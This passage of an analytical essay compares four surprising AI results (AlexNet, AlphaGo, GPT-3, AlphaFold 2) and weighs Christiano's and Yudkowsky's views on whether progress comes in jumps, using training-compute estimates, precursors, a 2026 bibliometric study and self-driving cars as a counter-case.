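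| Time until the public noticed | 6 weeks for deep learning, longer for AlexNet itself | Under 2 months after the first announcement | 2.5 years | The same day |

### Sudden effort on a neglected problem

Paul Christiano attributes big jumps mainly to neglect. When few people work on a problem, easy improvements go unfound, and a well-funded team that suddenly takes it up can make years of progress at once. In a crowded field, somebody has usually made the easy improvements already, so progress comes in small steps.

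Go fits this closely, and so does the much smaller jump that nearly the same method produced in chess, where programmers had already worked far harder. (Strong chess programs also draw most of their games, which leaves less room for a large lead, so neglect may not be the whole explanation.)

The other three cases fit less well. The easiest part of effort to compare is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that went into adjusting the network:

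| Result | Operations in training | Earlier or rival work |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | about $5\times10^{17}$ | $2.6\times10^{16}$ for a Swiss image network of 2011; $1.4\times10^{18}$ for a Google language model of 2007 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | about $2\times10^{20}$ | Very little for programs built on tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | above $10^{23}$ | Less than a tenth of this for any model before DeepMind's own AlphaGo Master |
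| GPT-3, 2020 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | $8.5\times10^{21}$ for RoBERTa, a Facebook language model of 2019; about $10^{23}$ for Meena, a Google chatbot of early 2020 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ | 25 to 50 times less for the best academic groups |

The figures for the Swiss network, the 2007 language model and RoBERTa come from Epoch AI, and those for AlphaGo Zero and Meena from Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. The figure for GPT-3 converts OpenAI's own. The rest are rough calculations from the hardware. AlexNet's two cards could each do about 1.6 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, for five and a half days, they would have done

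$$2 \times \frac{1.6\times10^{12}}{3} \times 475{,}000 \approx 5\times10^{17}$$

operations. That is only about a third of what Google had spent on a language model five years earlier, so big companies had long owned enough hardware to train AlexNet. The team had three people. If there was a jump in effort, it was in the labelled photographs, which every rival also had.

GPT-3 used far more computation than earlier language models, but its field was not neglected, since Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all training large ones. It took 37 times as much computation as RoBERTa but only about three times as much as Meena. Compared with AI as a whole, it was not a jump. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* cites a 2018 estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that training computation grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, doubling every 3.4 months. Multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000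 gives $1.5\times10^{23}$, which is roughly AlphaGo Zero's, so this trend runs from one of the four surprises to another. At that rate, training computation would have doubled nine more times between October 2017 and May 2020. GPT-3 used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, or one doubling, so it was more than two years behind the trend.

That comparison mostly shows how extreme AlphaGo Zero was. Amodei and Hernandez had only about 15 data points, and analysts sometimes leave DeepMind's two giant Go programs out of later versions of the trend because they fit it so badly.

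AlphaFold 2 used perhaps a hundredth of GPT-3's computation. Its field was already large, so the jump in effort came mainly from concentrating enough people and machines in one team.

One critic of Christiano objected that a field has no fixed boundaries. Before the Wright brothers flew, hardly anyone was building heavier-than-air machines, but many people were building balloons and airships, so aviation was either neglected or fairly crowded, depending on whether balloons and airships count. After any surprise, it is easy to define the field as the winning method and then find that few people were working on it. In 2012, many groups worked on image recognition, but very few worked on large convolutional networks for photographs.

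Christiano answered that if small groups with unforeseen methods often overtook large fields, the histories of solar panels, rockets and semiconductors would be full of such cases, and he thinks they are rare. In his view, a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody notices it until it wins, but in a large field people see it improving and invest in it well before then. Another participant suggested that progress should be jumpier in more narrowly defined fields, because there are fewer separate efforts to average out. The critic accepted this but doubted that averaging smooths out the things that matter, since a few advances have far more effect than all the others. It might also be that fields grow large because they advance in many small steps, which gives many ordinary researchers work to do.

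One way to define a field is to count everyone trying to improve the score used to measure the lead. AlexNet's lead is measured in ImageNet error, so its field is everyone who was trying to lower that error. By this rule, Go had the fewest people, followed by ImageNet with six teams in 2012, protein structure with dozens of groups, and language modelling with some of the world's largest companies. The leads shrink in roughly the same order, from six years or more to two or less. This supports Christiano only modestly, because four cases would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, the ranges overlap, and it is easier to rank the fields this way when one already knows the leads.

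### A precursor that people could have read

All four results had a precursor, and the intervals between precursor and result are fairly similar. There were 14 months between the Switchboard speech result and AlexNet, 13 between the move-predicting networks and the news about Fan Hui, 15 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 24 between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. If Xu's 2016 paper on protein contacts counts as the precursor of AlphaFold 2, the last interval becomes four years.

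People looking back can nearly always find a precursor. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before Fermi's pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so, but that didn't help anyone outside the building foresee it.

A precursor is only useful as a warning if such results are rare when no breakthrough is coming. Suppose a field has a 5% chance of a breakthrough in the next two years, and that every breakthrough has a precursor. If a quarter of uneventful periods also produce a promising result of the same kind, then after seeing one, an observer should put the odds at

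$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{1}{0.25} \approx 0.21$$

which is a probability of about 17%. If only one uneventful period in twenty produces such a result, the probability rises to 51%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between them depends on how many promising results lead nowhere, and nobody seems to have counted those. There were certainly some, including the speech networks of around 1990.

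The precursors often had discouraging scores, as the 2014 Go network and GPT-2 did. The improvement in results as networks grew was more informative, and researchers had published evidence of it for both Go and language models before the breakthroughs. Readers could have learned something from this evidence at the time, but not when a program would beat Lee Sedol or what GPT-3 would be able to do.

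Some forecasters predicted AI progress without relying on any precursor. Gwern recalls that decades ago the roboticist Hans Moravec used the falling price of computing to estimate when AI would become feasible. He expected insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. Gwern thinks these forecasts are holding up. They were useful for planning a career, but they predicted only the decade, not the method, so a vision researcher in 2011 could not have learned from them to stop refining Fisher vectors.

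### Insiders knew first

Insiders were less surprised in all four cases, mainly because they had already seen the scores. Their milder surprise is therefore weak evidence that they have better judgement than other experts. Testing that would require knowing what they expected before they had results, and hardly any of them wrote it down.

GPT-3 is the most useful case here because its makers had measured the loss but not the new abilities, and could forecast only the loss. Insiders therefore seem to have an advantage in forecasting what they have been measuring, with little sign of one elsewhere.

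Christiano adds that when a company puts 20 person-years into a project before announcing anything, steady progress inside the company can look like a jump to everyone else, as happened with AlphaGo. In 2021 he thought such projects were becoming rarer.

### Smaller jumps as the field grows

Christiano expects jumps to shrink as a technology becomes important. The first version of an invention is usually too poor to matter much, as the Wright brothers' plane was for the travel business. By the time the technology does matter, many people are working on it and its progress is easier to predict. He saw AlexNet as an early prototype that greatly changed people's views, and thought later advances in deep learning were larger but less surprising.

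AI has become an industry. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on training large models has been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the most advanced ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The table *Compute-intensive models* estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took $4.6\times10^{26}$ operations, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-3.

AlphaGo's lead was larger than AlexNet's, so the leads do not shrink steadily over time. But GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 were probably both less than five years ahead, and the first reasoning models, in 2024, were one or two years ahead. These figures are compatible with Christiano's view. However, Go was both an early case and a neglected problem, and four or five results are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of neglect.

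Yudkowsky replies that steady progress in a technology need not have steady effects. His clearest example is again the nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces $k$ new ones on average, the number after $n$ generations is

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

After ten thousand generations, $k = 0.999$ leaves one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while $k = 1.001$ leaves 22,000 for every one. Raising $k$ by a fifth of one percent would therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Yudkowsky thinks AI has thresholds too. AlphaFold 1 was a forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to begin replacing laboratory work.

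Christiano answers that engineers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve gradually. Something that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, as the height at which machines could fly did in 1903, but he expects quantities like the cost of travel per mile to change slowly. AlphaFold 2 is a problem for this reply because the field was trying to improve accuracy, which rose by a few years' worth of progress, yet the usefulness of the predictions rose much more.

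Gwern's argument that trends continue only because new methods arrive is another challenge to Christiano. Every case except language models supports it, since the older methods in vision, Go and protein structure had all slowed or stalled before new ones replaced them. Extrapolating from any of those older methods would have given badly wrong forecasts, while extrapolating the scores over a long period would have worked better. Gwern objects that after the event one can always find some measure or period that fits a straight line.

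A forecaster who has no idea when the next method will arrive can still use a crude rule. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the default assumption is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. For one that has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is

$$1 - \frac{7}{7+2} \approx 22\%$$

This is low enough that betting against the trend in any one year is unattractive, but a forecaster who relied on many such trends would expect some to break.

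In November 2021 a program called EfficientZero gave the two men a test case. It learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, and its scores were nearly three times the previous best. Yudkowsky suggested that this might refute Christiano's view. Gwern guessed that an earlier program would have needed about four times as much practice to play as well, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of four times and two times. Counting in doublings, that makes

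$$\frac{2}{(2+1)/2} - 1 \approx 0.3 \text{ years}$$

ahead of trend, so on these guesses the jump was small. Christiano also pointed out that few people had been trying hard on this test. Yudkowsky replied that if neglect excuses a jump there, the decisive advance in AI could also come from a corner that few people had been working on. This is the boundary problem again, and here it favours Yudkowsky, because nobody knows in advance which corner will matter.

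Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on bets, since each thought that ordinary forecasts already fitted his own view. They eventually recorded estimates for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. It happened in July 2025, which was 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky. The one-bit difference is small and comes from a single event.

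Christiano's critic in the argument over boundaries suggested that a new idea may barely raise the best score when it arrives, because the first version is rough, but changes how fast scores improve afterwards. This fits the evidence better than either man's position. AlexNet and the first reasoning models both had fairly modest leads, and progress sped up after each. The sudden gaps may have shrunk, but the changes of pace and the surprise to forecasters have not obviously done so. Few experts expected the Navier–Stokes solution as early as 2026, when AI was already one of the largest industries in the world.

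### Faster responses

Each adoption that can be timed in the opening table took about a year, so the times don't support some people's expectation that the field will react more quickly to each new surprise.

The response to AlexNet was already very fast. New techniques rarely take over so quickly, according to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post with plots of contest results. Because the contest was yearly, its results can't show a response faster than a year. Matching GPT-3 within a year took far more effort than copying AlexNet had.

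The public's response depended mostly on whether there was something to watch, as with the Seoul match, or to try, as with ChatGPT.

An October 2026 study gives a broader picture of how research changes after a breakthrough. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive words, meaning words that are prominent in that abstract but rare in others. For each year they counted how many papers had each word among their ten, and then measured how unequal the counts were with the Gini coefficient. If the counts from smallest to largest are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

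$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Four words that appear equally often give 0, while four words with counts of 1, 1, 1 and 7 give 0.45. A higher figure means more papers share the same few topics.

The coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, including the years after AlexNet, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. The turning point was the year in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same years. Lu and colleagues also tracked 919,000 occasions on which a researcher moved between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of the moves ended in AI. (They describe the likeliest movers as mid-career, with a peak at "age 31.8". But their methods count age from a researcher's first paper, which would put these people in their fifties.)

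This is good evidence that the later wave spread through more of computer science than AlexNet did, but not that people responded faster. The measure covers all of computer science, so it would hardly have changed even if a few dozen vision groups had switched entirely to deep learning in 2013. It also depends on vocabulary, and if researchers use language models to write abstracts, the wording may become more uniform even where the topics do not.

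A second measure did change after AlexNet. Lu and colleagues treat each noun as an idea, which becomes established once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and dies after three years below that level. The share of new ideas rose after 2012 and again after 2017, and each time it later fell. The total number of living ideas grew towards a ceiling and then dropped below it, by a little after AlexNet and by a lot after the Transformer. The researchers conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up their ideas sooner. But they chose 2012 and 2017 as the dividing lines before they fitted the curves, so the method would have produced separate cycles whether or not the breakthroughs caused them. The end of the series is also unreliable, because whether a noun from 2025 counts as established depends on the papers of 2026. The researchers say that the period since 2022 is too short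 for a firm conclusion.

They repeated the idea count, but not the concentration measure, on structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. The number of new ideas rose and fell as electron microscopes became good enough to show proteins in near-atomic detail, then did so again, more weakly, from late 2018, when AlphaFold 1 won its first contest. After AlphaFold, the number of living ideas grew much more than the number of new ones. They think this is probably because predicted structures let biologists return to problems they had almost given up on. Computer vision researchers had responded differently, by dropping their old methods. A third rise, from 2024, has no established explanation.

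### What the four successes leave out

People remember these four results because they were surprising and they worked. A pattern that fits all four may fit many failures equally well. Self-driving cars are a good case for checking this.

In 2004 the US military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got further than about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course with traffic. Google hired some of the best engineers from those races and started its own project in 2009. By August 2012 its cars had driven 300,000 miles. The following month, weeks before the ImageNet results, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years.

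Self-driving cars came late, even though in autumn 2012 they showed every warning sign in the opening table: a striking precursor, a rich company that had suddenly put money and staff into a neglected problem, and confident insiders. Google's project, by then called Waymo, began carrying selected families around Phoenix in 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, three years after Brin's date and in one metropolitan area. Brin was right only on a loose reading. Elon Musk was wrong on any reading. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Anyone who had given the New York trip a 90% chance received 3.3 bits of surprise when it didn't happen, as much as from a success they had put at 10%.

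Yudkowsky's point about thresholds helps explain the delay. A car that handles 99% of situations is of little use if someone must always be ready to take over, so years of steady improvement produced almost nothing that people could use. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per hundred million miles, and 300,000 miles of testing could not show that a car was anywhere near that safe. Mislabeling a photograph does little harm by comparison, which is one reason AlexNet could be a breakthrough with an error rate of 16%.

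Pessimists have made bad forecasts too. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that models beyond GPT-3 would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Five years after GPT-3, language models were winning gold medals in mathematics. A list of failed forecasts should include ones like this as well as Musk's, or it will be as selective as the list of successes.

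A fair reference class would contain cases that someone chose before knowing how they turned out. It could include every result that specialists called promising in a given year, every dated promise by a major company, or every unusually large training run. A list of large training runs would include projects that few people now count as great surprises. Epoch AI lists a 2016 Google system that used 800 chips to design networks for classifying small pictures, and OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, which used 1,536 chips in 2019. Both were big jumps in effort, which suggests that such a jump isn't enough to produce a great surprise.

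Registered forecasts already provide a small class of this kind. Steinhardt's contest covered four tests, and the AI Digest survey for 2025 covered five more. AI did better than the forecasts on five of the nine (competition mathematics, general exams, video recognition, computer tasks and hacking), about as well on two, and worse on altered pictures and software faults. The organisers picked these tests in advance, so hindsight can't explain why AI beat the forecasts more often than it fell short. But all nine date from 2021 to 2025, when progress was unusually fast, and none required a machine to work safely in the physical world.
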